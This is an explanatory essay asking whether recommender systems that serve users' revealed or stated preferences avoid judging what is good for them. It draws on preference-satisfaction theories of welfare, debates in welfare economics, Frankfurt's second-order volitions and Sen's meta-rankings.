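# Whether recommender systems that satisfy user preferences avoid judging what is good for users

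## Recommender objectives, kinds of preference and three senses of neutrality

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a website or app, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on YouTube or TikTok, or products in an online shop. *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (4TU.Ethics, 2026) recounts that Paul Resnick and Hal Varian gave these systems their name in 1997. The name presents them as a kind of help. The companies that run them often defend them as neutral, saying that a recommender gives people what they want and takes no view on what is good for them. Critics reply that people want conflicting things, so whoever builds the system has to decide which of these to satisfy, and that this decision may depend on a view of what is good for the user.

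### One evening and several preferences

A user opens a video app in bed late one evening and watches ten short videos. When a friend asks the next morning, she says she would rather have watched two. She also wishes she did not find the videos so hard to leave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, in which that person prefers one thing to another. The evening gives evidence of conflicting preferences. She kept choosing another video over putting the phone down, so an observer can infer a revealed preference for ten videos over two. What she told her friend is a stated preference for two over ten. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates the same gap by comparing the music he claims to like with the record of what he plays.

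Both of these are first-order preferences, because both are about videos. Her wish to find the app easier to leave is about her own wanting, which makes it a second-order preference. Philosophers usually trace this idea to Harry Frankfurt. Ashton and Franklin (2022), who write about recommenders, call this kind of preference a meta-preference. When someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, they call it a guilty pleasure. Their scheme also allows for a "guilty hatred", which would cover a person who can't stand jogging and wishes she liked it.

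Suppose that on Sunday she thinks the evening over. She remembers that she had a wretched day and that three of the videos came from her sister, and she decides that five would have been about right. That is a reflective preference, one she endorses after thinking about it. It differs both from what she did and from the quick answer she gave her friend over breakfast. Some philosophers idealise the notion further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson, who has in mind the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The entry notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those preferences would be.

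A preference is long-term if its object lies far in the future, regardless of how much thought went into it. Someone may want to speak Italian by next summer without ever having considered why. A short-term preference can also be reflective, as when an exhausted person thinks carefully about her evening and concludes that she wants an hour of silly videos. Stated, reflective and long-term preferences are easy to confuse because they favour the same choice in the stock examples, such as the dieter and the late-night viewer.

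### How the app picks the next video

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) used company blog posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents to piece together an outline of the design that large platforms share.

1. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules.
2. A fast, rough program gathers candidates from what remains, perhaps 500 of them. Google, in a course for developers, describes YouTube's version as reducing billions of videos to hundreds or thousands.
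3. A larger model predicts how this user would react to each candidate: how likely she is to click on it, like it, comment on it or share it.
4. A formula combines the predictions into one score per item, usually by giving each kind of reaction a weight and adding up the results.
5. The system sorts the items by score. It then adjusts the order a little, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen, and shows her the top of the list.

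Steps 3 and 4 differ in kind. A prediction that she will like a video can turn out right or wrong, and engineers train the models on past behaviour to get as many predictions right as they can. The weights can't be checked this way, because her history doesn't determine how many likes a comment is worth. People at the company either choose the weights themselves or choose an overall quantity, such as how many users come back, and let an algorithm find the weights that raise it most. The quantity they want the system to maximise is its objective.

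Clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time are called engagement, and when they make up most of the score, people say that the platform "optimises for engagement". According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The score typically also includes penalties, for example for items that look like low-quality news. It is meant to express the value of showing an item to one user in one context, which they describe as some combination of value to the user, the item's creator, the platform and society. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) says more bluntly that the process ends with the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals".

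Designers of recommender systems need an objective. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news app, where a rule against false stories does not determine which true stories to pick.

From our user's evening, the app records ten views, how long each lasted and perhaps a like or two. It doesn't record her remark to her friend or her wish. A company can try to learn about such things by asking users. Facebook, for example, announced that its feed would begin to consider how likely a user was to want to see a story at the top, as well as how likely she was to like, click, comment on or share it. Companies also give some weight to the longer term when they re-rank items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute explains that a less varied feed may keep people more engaged today but make the platform worse for them over time.

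### From Samuelson to the click

The practice of inferring what people want from what they do is older than software. Economists once explained choice by assuming that people pick what they expect to please them most. But nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and by the 1930s economists had fallen back on ranking options by preference, without considering how those preferences feel. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and "start anew", dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind.

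If a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, she has revealed that she ranks X at least as high as Y. To get a usable ranking out of many such choices, economists add a consistency condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If she picks X when Y is available, she must not pick Y and leave X from any other set that contains both.

People break this rule for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He reversed his choice between tea and going home because he learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine. The other options available can change what a choice means, and in a feed the software selects those options.

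Samuelson himself had softened his position by 1947, when he accepted that his approach and the older one could complement each other, according to lecture notes by the economist Isaac. Most economists did not adopt the radical version of his approach, and continued to think of preferences as something in people's heads and of choices as evidence for them.

His proposal was in any case about what economists should mean by "preference". It does not imply that people are better off with what they choose. By his definition our user preferred ten videos to two, and this only redescribes what she did. To conclude that the ten videos were good for her takes further premises, and the economist Bernheim, writing in 2016, sets out the ones that standard welfare economics relies on:

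- Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
- Our judgments follow coherent, stable preferences.
- Those preferences guide our choices, and when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

With these in hand an economist can swap a hard question for an easy one. Is Norma better off with a salad than with a sandwich? Find out which she would choose. (Bernheim himself rejects the premise about stable preferences and repairs the other two.)

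A person can accept either of these two claims without the other. The philosopher Daniel Hausman criticises attempts to define preferences by choices and attempts to define welfare by preferences. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which are tastes that would explain what a person did, from "normative preferences", which represent her actual interests. Passive choice is one reason the two can differ, and an app that starts the next video unless the user stops it gives her many passive choices.

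Recommender research has tended to make both claims at once. The inference has the same form as Samuelson's, though engineers may not have had him in mind. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating these systems treats behaviour, above all clicks, as the ground truth for whether users are satisfied. *IncVNM* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, even treats the order of clicks as an order of preference. If a shopper sees five products, clicks the third, then the first, and scrolls on, the method records four comparisons: she prefers the third to the first, and the first to each of the three she didn't click. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find that the field justifies its systems in the same way, by claiming that they make users better off by estimating what users prefer and recommending accordingly.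 They think this justification is defective.

A user also clicks on a video before she has seen it, so her choice depends on what she expects it to be. Bernheim gives an example that fits, though it isn't about software. Norma chooses between two closed boxes. She picks the yellow one because she remembers it as holding bananas, which she likes better than the apples in the red one. In fact the yellow box holds pears, which she likes less than apples. Norma is mistaken about what is in the box, not about which fruit she likes, and a user who clicks on a thumbnail can be mistaken about the video in the same way.

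### The neutrality defence

The defence of recommenders starts from the idea that few people would want a software company to decide how they ought to spend their evenings. In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Mosseri (2016), then head of product for Facebook's feed, wrote that the company was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about" and aimed to deliver what "an individual person most wants to see". He described the ideal feed as the ten stories a user would pick as most important to her if she could look through thousands every day. Nobody does this, so the choice is hypothetical, and it seems much closer to a reflective preference than to a click. He also acknowledged that the policy was good for business.

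Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the defence more personally in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. Asked about AI companions, he cited what he called one of his core principles for designing products, that people are smart and "know what's valuable in their lives". He said that when a designer thinks something is bad for users but they find it really valuable, in his experience "they're right and you're wrong" most of the time. Patel was broadly sympathetic, but wondered whether people who use TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend on it.

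A defender doesn't have to treat viewing time as the measure of what people want. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning*, Block and Sulkin (2026) report on a February 2026 trial in Los Angeles over the effects of Meta's apps on teenagers. Zuckerberg testified that he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month", but acknowledged that the company had pursued something like that in the past.

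Bernheim supplies the best reasons for deferring to people in this way. A person's view of her life should carry the most weight because it is her life, and because experience is private. Only our user knows what the tenth video was like for her at the end of that day, and a designer can at most make an educated guess. Bernheim grants that people make mistakes, but he thinks the ones economists have documented are, like Norma's with the boxes, errors about what leads to what. When an observer understands the facts no better than the user does and still insists that she wasted her evening, they disagree about what a good life is, and nothing objective favours the observer. So the defender can admit that misleading thumbnails distort clicks, and ask for better thumbnails and better measurement. The case for deference is stronger at scale, because a platform that acted on strong views about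 how to spend an evening would apply them to millions of strangers, while a friend with such views affects one person.

None of this commits the defender to a theory of welfare. He may have firm opinions about what makes a life go well and still think he should not act on them when recommending things to other people.

He most wants to avoid paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for her own good. Stray and colleagues imagine a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, where research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart her expressed intention to watch them. Doing so for her sake would be paternalism, whether or not it was justified. Removing a video because it harasses somebody else would not be paternalism, because the reason is another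 person's good.

The company would be acting paternalistically if it stopped everyone after two videos for their own good without asking them. The case is less clear if our user set the limit herself at four in the afternoon, because the app would then override what she wants at midnight to do what she asked for earlier.

### Three senses of neutrality

The word "neutral" can mean several things here, and a system may be neutral in one sense while failing to be so in another.

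A system is *neutral about content* if it ranks no activity as better or worse in itself. An app that sorts purely by predicted viewing time is neutral in this sense, because it puts a lecture on Bach above a clip of a man falling off a pier only if it predicts that the user will watch the lecture for longer. When Mosseri wrote that Facebook did not favour specific kinds of sources or ideas, he was claiming neutrality about content, although he promised in the same post to put friends and family near the top.

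A recommender is *neutral about welfare* if its operator makes no claim about what makes a life go well. For example, a feed that lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, is neutral in this sense if its operator says only that this is what it does. An operator who adds that users are better off because they get what they prefer is no longer neutral, having adopted the preference-satisfaction theory, on which a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) lists this theory beside two rivals. One locates welfare in mental states such as happiness or pleasure, and the other in goods such as health, education and friendship, which count whether or not the person wants them.

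And it is *neutral about which preferences count* if it requires no value judgment to choose among a person's conflicting preferences, or among ways of measuring them. An easy case is a different user who watches two videos, says she wanted to watch two, and has no conflicting preference. The company can log her behaviour or survey her and get the same answer.

Imagine two versions of a video app. One ranks videos by how long a user is likely to watch, and the other by how likely she is to say in a survey the next morning that they were worth her time. Both are neutral about content because neither favors particular subjects, but that neutrality gives the company no reason to pick one version over the other, and the two could easily recommend different videos. If the staff pick viewing time because they believe that what people do shows what is good for them, they have made a claim about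 welfare. If they pick the survey because they trust her judgment the next morning more than her judgment while watching, they have made an evaluative choice among her preferences. They might also pick viewing time simply because it sells more advertising. They would then be making no claim about what is good for her, but the app would still serve the preference she showed while watching over the one she reported the next morning.

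## Philosophical arguments: is the user's good the satisfaction of preferences?

If staff rank videos by viewing time because they think people are better off with what they choose, they are relying on the preference-satisfaction theory, which several prominent philosophers reject. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Roberto Fumagalli explains that a preference is satisfied in this theory when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. For example, if someone wants her old school to stay open, her preference is satisfied for as long as it is open, even in years when she never thinks about it.

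### Three accounts of one evening

The woman who watched ten short videos in bed said the next morning that she would rather have watched two. A mental-state theorist asks how the evening and the tired day after it felt to her. An objective-list theorist asks about her sleep and her contact with her sister, who had sent three of the videos. Both can reach a verdict without knowing what she preferred. For a preference theorist, only her preferences matter, and he has to say which one he means because she had more than one.

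Preference-satisfaction, hedonist and objective-list theories of well-being often agree about what is good for someone, since most people prefer pleasant evenings, good health and friends. They disagree about someone who follows a distant war every night because she thinks she ought to know about it. She gets what she prefers but feels worse for it, and an objective-list theorist may or may not count the knowledge as a good.

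A company that justifies its recommender by the preference theory therefore takes a side in the dispute about welfare. Its position may be right, but hedonists, who equate welfare with pleasure, and list theorists reject it.

The preference-satisfaction theory is neutral about content, because it lets each person's preferences determine what is good for her. A defender might argue that this makes it a special case among theories of welfare. But hedonism is neutral about content too. A hedonist ranks a Bach lecture and a pratfall only by the pleasure they produce, yet nobody would call hedonism neutral about welfare.

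Another response is to stipulate a definition. Fumagalli notes that some welfare economists say they use "welfare" to mean nothing more than a person's preference ranking. On this definition, one can say that a feed raises welfare without taking a view of what is good for users. But the claim then gives no reason to think that users are better off, because it means only that they got what they ranked higher.

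Some researchers adopt a welfare goal openly. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that nobody has shown why more accurate predictions should improve collective well-being, and that machine learning needs an economic framework that explicitly aims at social welfare. Their proposal at least states the disputed premise, so readers can argue with it.

### Mistakes, other people's lives and poor options

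A user with migraines watches a video that promotes pills as a cure and orders them, but they have no effect. She got what she chose and is no better off, so it seems that welfare can't consist in satisfying whatever preferences people happen to have. One reply is to count more of her actual preferences. She also wants to be rid of the migraines and to keep her money, and she wants both more than she wants the pills. This reply works as long as the user has a stronger preference that buying the pills fails to satisfy. Most preference theorists make a larger change and count only the preferences she would have if she knew the facts.

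Even when a person knows the facts, satisfying a preference that isn't about her own life may not benefit her. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that a person can prefer to suffer some harm so that somebody else doesn't have to. She is neither mistaken nor irrational, but satisfying her preference need not benefit her. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which one person wants another's life to go well. The other's life does go well, but the first person never hears of it, and his own life seems no better.

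The obvious fix is to count only preferences about one's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. A mother's wish for her son to be happy, for example, could be about her life or his. Fanciullo instead distinguishes two kinds of preference. A behavioural preference reflects everything that moves a person to act, including duty and dread, so people always choose what they most prefer in this sense. A genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels her. Someone who loathes the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioural preference for going and a genuine preference for staying at home. Someone whose only known options are ten or twenty minutes of torture will choose ten, but that doesn't make the ten minutes good for her.

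Fanciullo concludes that a person becomes at least somewhat better off whenever a genuine preference appears to her to be satisfied. The word "appears" lets the theory handle Parfit's case, but it has two drawbacks. It implies that a man who falsely believes his family loves him gains something from that belief, and it brings the theory close to the view that welfare is a matter of pleasure. Fanciullo accepts that the man gains something and leaves the second issue open.

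If he is right, clicks and viewing time accurately record behavioural preferences, but those are the wrong thing to measure. He thinks the link between choices and genuine preferences is too weak for choices even to be evidence of genuine preferences. Asking people is better but unreliable, because they misreport their own feelings. However, his examples are going to the dentist and attending early meetings, which people do largely out of duty. Duty has less influence on what people watch in bed, so those choices are probably better evidence of genuine preferences than he allows.

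The third objection concerns people who want little because they have been offered little. The political theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People can likewise adjust their wants to what is available without noticing, and Elster called the results adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had come to accept malnutrition or unfair pay as normal. She saw their not asking for more as a poor reason to think they had enough. She argued that governments should instead secure a list of capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and education.

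Preference theorists can reply that these women would want more if they knew what else was possible. Some would, but a person can know exactly what she is missing and still not want it. Adaptation is also not always bad. A man of forty who gives up hope of playing football for Brazil and joins a Sunday team has adapted too, and is surely better off. To distinguish his case from the underpaid worker's, a theorist has to judge either which options were too poor or which ways of coming to want less are acceptable. A feed raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because someone who sees only celebrity gossip and after a year wants nothing else will look like a contented user in the log.

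### Harsanyi's informed chooser and Railton's adviser

The economist John Harsanyi proposed the best-known standard for correcting preferences. The preferences that count are those a person would have if she knew every fact relevant to her choice and were in the frame of mind that best helps her choose rationally. This standard resolves the case of the migraine pills, and perhaps that of anything bought in a panic. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Some philosophers reject this moral filter because what is good for a person is a different question from what is morally good. The filter would not exclude the generous preferences in Fanciullo's example.

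Full information creates another difficulty, because a person who had it might want things that are no use to the person who lacks it. Someone who knew how every television series ended would have little desire to watch one. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked instead what the fully informed version of a person would want for her actual, uninformed self. This informed adviser can recommend the series. The adviser can also want more for an underpaid worker than she wants for herself, knowing what her life could be like. The adviser is less helpful in cases of self-sacrifice, because an adviser who cares about other people may want her to make the sacrifice.

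According to *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, even leading critics think Railton's question improves on Harsanyi's, but they doubt the adviser has any authority. The philosopher Don Loeb argues that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's wishes, even those for her, bear on her good.

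Anyone who uses either standard has to specify the idealising conditions, and the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden call notions such as complete information "inescapably normative". Some conditions require more judgement than others. If an app tells a user what is in a video before she clicks, it corrects a belief, and hardly anyone would accuse it of imposing an ideal of life on her. Specifying the right state of mind is harder. She might be in it at four in the afternoon, when she is rested and slightly bored, or at midnight, when she knows how bad the day has been. Giving the afternoon priority assumes that people judge their lives best when they are calm, which is plausible when they are choosing a mortgage but less so when they want comfort.

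The information condition has a similar problem, as another philosopher, Alexander Sarch, has argued. If full information includes the truth about what welfare is, the theory doesn't explain welfare, because the adviser already knows the answer. If full information leaves that out, someone has to decide which facts are relevant. An engineer who wants a model to predict what users would choose "on reflection" faces the same decisions about how long users should reflect and what they should know.

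### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli concedes to critics that people's actual preferences often rest on wrong information or change with the wording of the question. He also finds the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited intelligence too remote from them, and calls the version of the theory based on those preferences untenable. He defends an intermediate version, in which welfare consists in satisfying the preferences a person forms on accurate information and with considered judgement. Such preferences may still be somewhat ill-informed and partly inconsistent. How much a person needs to know can vary with the choice, so choosing a short video presumably requires less knowledge than choosing a pension.

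Sugden and his co-authors object that theories of this kind assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us, which psychology gives no reason to believe in. Fumagalli answers that an economist can test whether preferences meet the conditions without assuming such an agent. He cites a rule from Bernheim and his fellow economist Antonio Rangel, under which option A is unambiguously better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If her choices between them change with the circumstances, it is indeterminate which is better for her, unless one of the choices rested on a demonstrable mistake about what was on offer.

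One afternoon our user limits herself to two videos, and at midnight she overrides the limit. She knows what she is doing both times, so the rule doesn't determine which preference counts. Critics of recommenders worry about just this kind of conflict.

The critics also say that nobody can find out what people's informed preferences are. Fumagalli replies that economists have several ways of narrowing them down. If a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, an economist can build on her remaining consistent choices. In experiments, people who notice such a circle tend to want to correct it, which is sensible, because someone who pays a little for each swap ends up back where she started with less money. If what a person will pay for something depends on how the seller describes it, the economist can report a range. Eye-tracking can show whether she looked at all the options, and factual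 questions can show whether she understood them. Bernheim admits that an economist can learn little from his method where inconsistency is pervasive, but Fumagalli thinks it rarely is. He may be right about shopping, but the claim would need separate evidence for feeds.

He concedes that to reconstruct a person's informed preferences, an economist typically has to make evaluative assumptions about welfare. He does not count this against his theory, because the concept of welfare is itself partly evaluative, so anyone who says how well a person is doing typically makes such assumptions. This is a fair defence against rival theories, but it does not help a company that claims to have no view of the user's good.

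A deeper objection, made by Hausman and others, is that discovering what people would prefer differs from discovering what is good for them, whatever conditions are placed on the preferences. Fumagalli replies that a preference theorist can agree that friendship is good for people for its own sake, and only adds that it is good for them because they would prefer it if well informed. The theorist therefore doesn't have to provide a full list of goods. Fumagalli also says that every theory has some strange cases like Parfit's. His reply shows that the preference theory is compatible with other people's lists of goods. It gives much less reason to believe that preferences explain why things are good for people, since well-informed people might prefer friendship because it is good for them.

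Two further objections concern the idea of preference itself. The first is that philosophers and economists disagree about whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind. Fumagalli is willing to choose between these definitions according to the purpose. The second is that preferences should be replaced with desires or brain measurements. He replies that desires raise the same question about which ones count, and that a single brain process can lead to choices that are good or bad for people.

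### Doing without the theory

A defender of recommenders can claim that preferences are evidence of welfare without claiming that welfare consists in satisfying them. Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson take this view. When people are trying to benefit themselves and judge correctly what will do so, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them, whichever theory of welfare is correct.

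A company that took this seriously would check both conditions for each kind of signal it uses. When somebody looks up a recipe, cooks it and comes back for another by the same cook, she probably knew what she wanted and got it. Watching a video that started by itself at midnight is weaker evidence of what is good for the viewer. Hausman acknowledges that the conditions often don't both hold. Fumagalli adds that it is hard to tell whether preferences are reliable signs of welfare without some theory of what welfare is. According to Fanciullo, Hausman answers that economists can work with platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, for example that good friends usually make a life better and that people need enough to eat. A platform could similarly compare viewing time with how its users sleep and whether they see their friends. It would then be relying on a view of what is good for users, though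 one that few people would dispute.

There is also a political argument for respecting users' choices, and it needs no premise about welfare. Liberal philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls argue that because reasonable people disagree about how to live, whoever sets the common rules should not base them on one side's answer. A platform with hundreds of millions of users sets something like common rules for them, so a defender can say that it should defer to their choices for the same reason. But a company isn't a state. Users can leave, which makes its power less worrying, but the fact that they never elected it is a reason for more worry.

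The rule would require a recommender not to rank items by its operator's ideals, to disclose how it does rank them, and to let users change this. But a user's choices can conflict. At midnight, the limit our user set at four conflicts with her tap on the next video. An operator can let the latest choice win or let people bind themselves in advance. It can defend either policy by appeal to autonomy, without judging what is good for her, but it has still decided which of her preferences count.

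Sugden, also one of the sharpest critics of the preference theory, thinks economists should stop trying to work out what people really prefer and ask instead what opportunities they have. He argues that everyone has an interest in being able to satisfy whatever preferences they might come to have, including inconsistent ones. One set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other plus something she might conceivably want. Sugden pictures her as a responsible agent who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, so what she says the next morning gives nobody else a reason to overrule what she did at midnight.

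Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that the criterion can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other. If a user's options are everything in the app's library, every ordering of the library gives her the same opportunity, so ranking by viewing time ties with ranking by next-morning surveys. If her options are the ten items on the screen, one screen will seldom include everything on another. Either way, the criterion gives little guidance on how to order the items, which is most of what a recommender decides. It is more useful for judging features around the ranking, such as a working search box, a newest-first view or a choice among ranking methods, because each adds an option and takes none away.

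Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, raise two other problems with Sugden's criterion. It gives no guidance on people who say they have lost control, as some addicts do, and no clear way to separate skilful selling from manipulation. A baker who puts her best cakes in the window seems innocent, but a supermarket that pumps scent into the aisles to change customers' moods seems less so. An endless feed could be compared to the baker's display or to the supermarket's scent.

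### What recommender research assumes

Recommender researchers rarely choose among these positions explicitly, but Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has committed itself to one. Researchers usually claim that recommenders benefit users by serving their estimated preferences. Khosrowi and Beck call this a consequentialist justification based on welfare, meaning that it judges a system by its outcomes and ranks those outcomes by how fully people get what they prefer.

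They then find that the field has no coherent account of the links the justification needs, from choice to preference and from preference to welfare. Most of the research therefore lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, this research only alludes to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether the information recommenders use is really about welfare-relevant preferences. As a remedy, they outline a research programme that would draw on several disciplines to give recommenders a coherent basis in welfare theory.

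Milano, Taddeo and Floridi make a milder criticism in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*. They also find that the traditional task of "finding good items" is close to revealed preference, and that treating it as predicting preferences neglects where the preferences come from and how they vary with context. Their remedy is to count the interests of more parties, such as sellers and society at large. That may be right, but it leaves open what each user's interest consists of. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016) recommends considering what users say as well as what they do. This would give engineers better data, but they would still need a reason to think that what a user says she prefers is good for her.

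A company can respond to Khosrowi and Beck in two ways. It can adopt a theory of welfare-relevant preferences, perhaps Fumagalli's, and defend it in public. Or, if it wants to be neutral, it can stop claiming that its feed makes people better off and say only that it respects their choices or widens their opportunities.

### Four axioms and a change of context

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev show where the older economics breaks down. They count as "context" anything that affects a person's choice but, in the economist's judgement, doesn't matter for her welfare, such as the weather, her mood or the order of the options. They then identify four axioms that standard welfare economics satisfies together:

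- **Normative individualism.** X can be better for a person than Y only if she would choose X over Y in at least one context. If she would choose X in every context, then X is better for her.
- **Choice context-independence.** She makes the same choices in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for her is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, what she chooses is what is better for her.

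Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, and the other three are value judgements. If the behavioural claim holds, an economist doesn't have to choose among the three value judgements, because they all give the same answer. But people's choices often do depend on context. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

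Once choices shift like this, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence contradict each other. Our user chooses two videos at four in the afternoon and ten at midnight. If whatever she chooses is better for her, then what is good for her changes with the hour. If only one of these choices can be better for her, she is wrong at one of the two times, and somebody has to judge which. Normative individualism doesn't settle which, because she would choose each option in some context.

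Lecouteux and Mitrouchev sort the main schools of thought by which axioms each one keeps. Bernheim and Rangel keep all four axioms, but only by setting aside choices that conflict. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who proposed "nudging" people towards better choices, try to identify what a person would choose without her biases. The economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate preferences in laboratory experiments, where they expect context to interfere less. Sugden accepts each choice as the person makes it. Kahneman proposed measuring how experiences feel instead of relying on choices.

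| Approach | Normative individualism | Choice context-independence | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Yes | Yes, for the choices they use | Yes | Yes |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Harrison and Ross | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sugden | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kahneman | No | No | Yes | No |

Recommender researchers make these assumptions too, sometimes in passing. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a system that explicitly aims to maximise welfare. The paper acknowledges near the end that it implicitly assumes the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is on offer (a form of context-independence), and that this might not always hold.

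Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that labelling an influence "context" is itself a judgement. They imagine a voter who is influenced by a politician's visibility on social media, unaware that the politician's team has inflated it. An economist may be sure that the manipulation should matter to the voter, but the voter might learn of it and consider it normal campaigning. Similarly, an engineer who treats tiredness as noise in our user's midnight choices has decided that it shouldn't count, while the user may think that being tired was her whole reason for watching.

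Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism as the foundation and borrow the rest from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. They would treat a person's choices in different contexts rather like the votes of different citizens, and one could then ask what compromise bargaining between her conflicting preferences would produce. The idea suits a user whose preferences change during the day. However, Stray and colleagues warn that social choice methods don't relieve designers of consequential value judgements, because somebody must first decide what the vote is about. Here somebody would also have to decide which of the user's choices count as votes, and whether one made in the afternoon should count as much as one made at midnight.

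## Philosophical arguments: which of a user's desires should count?

Treating a person's choices as votes gives them equal weight, and many people would deny that they deserve it. They would say that a woman is less truly herself when she keeps tapping on an app at midnight than when she wishes, the next morning, that it were easier to leave. If they are right, a recommender's builders have a reason to serve the morning wish, and they may not need a theory of welfare to identify it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such wishes have any special authority.

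### Frankfurt's three addicts

The debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt wrote about desires rather than preferences. Desires need not compare two options, but they also divide into first-order and second-order. He thought animals other than humans have only first-order desires.

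Some second-order desires make no difference to what a person wants to do. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and he may lock it away in case he succeeds in craving it. Frankfurt therefore singled out second-order *volitions*. A person has one when she wants a desire she already has to be the one that moves her to act. Our user has a second-order volition if she lies in bed wanting both sleep and another video, and wants to act on her desire for sleep.

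Frankfurt then described three addicts who have the same irresistible craving for a drug and all take it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He sides with his desire to stop, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone with no second-order volitions. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He can still reason cleverly about how to get the drug.

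Three people who each watch ten videos a night could differ in the same way yet have identical viewing records. A feed that ranks by viewing time in effect treats all three as wantons. A fuller record might distinguish them, since an unwilling viewer may delete the app and reinstall it two days later, while a willing one may turn off the reminder to take a break.

Frankfurt meant this as an account of what a person is and when her will is free, not of what is good for her. He remarked that someone with complete freedom may still lack other good things. He also allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. For example, a man might want his contempt for comfort to determine what he does because he read a book about the Spartans.

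A conclusion about welfare requires a further premise. One possibility is that being moved by desires they disown is bad for people. Frankfurt describes such people as estranged from themselves, which lends this some support, but the estrangement would still have to be weighed against whatever they enjoy. Another is that second-order volitions are better evidence of what is good for someone because people have usually thought harder before forming them. That is an empirical claim, and the man with the book about the Spartans is a counterexample to any strict version of it. A third is that welfare consists in satisfying the desires by which a person wants to be moved. This is a new version of the preference-satisfaction theory, and it implies that the willing addict is doing very well.

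### Sen's rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar idea in *Rational Fools* (1977) by criticising his own discipline. He objected that economists gave each person one preference ordering and used it to describe her choices, represent her welfare, reflect her interests and summarise what she thinks she ought to do. Sen granted that such a person could be "rational" in the thin sense of choosing consistently, but wrote that if she had no use for the distinctions among these things, she "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

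Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this was unfair, because he would have taken the small one. The other asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of manners, although the large one would have been better for him. Sen called this kind of motive commitment, and distinguished it from sympathy, where another person's good fortune makes one feel better. An observer who saw only the choice of the small apple would draw the wrong conclusion about the boy's welfare. Sen therefore wanted economists to use other evidence, "including introspection and discussion", a phrase the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) quotes in *Recommended Selves*.

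He also proposed describing people by a meta-ranking, which is their ranking of the preference orders they could have. Our user can watch two, five or ten videos. Her choice at midnight fits the order ten, five, two. Over breakfast her order was two, five, ten, and when she thought it over on Sunday it was perhaps five, two, ten. She might think it best to have Sunday's preferences, next best to have the breakfast ones, and worst to have the midnight ones. This is more informative than a single second-order volition, because it covers what she would settle for as well as what she would like most.

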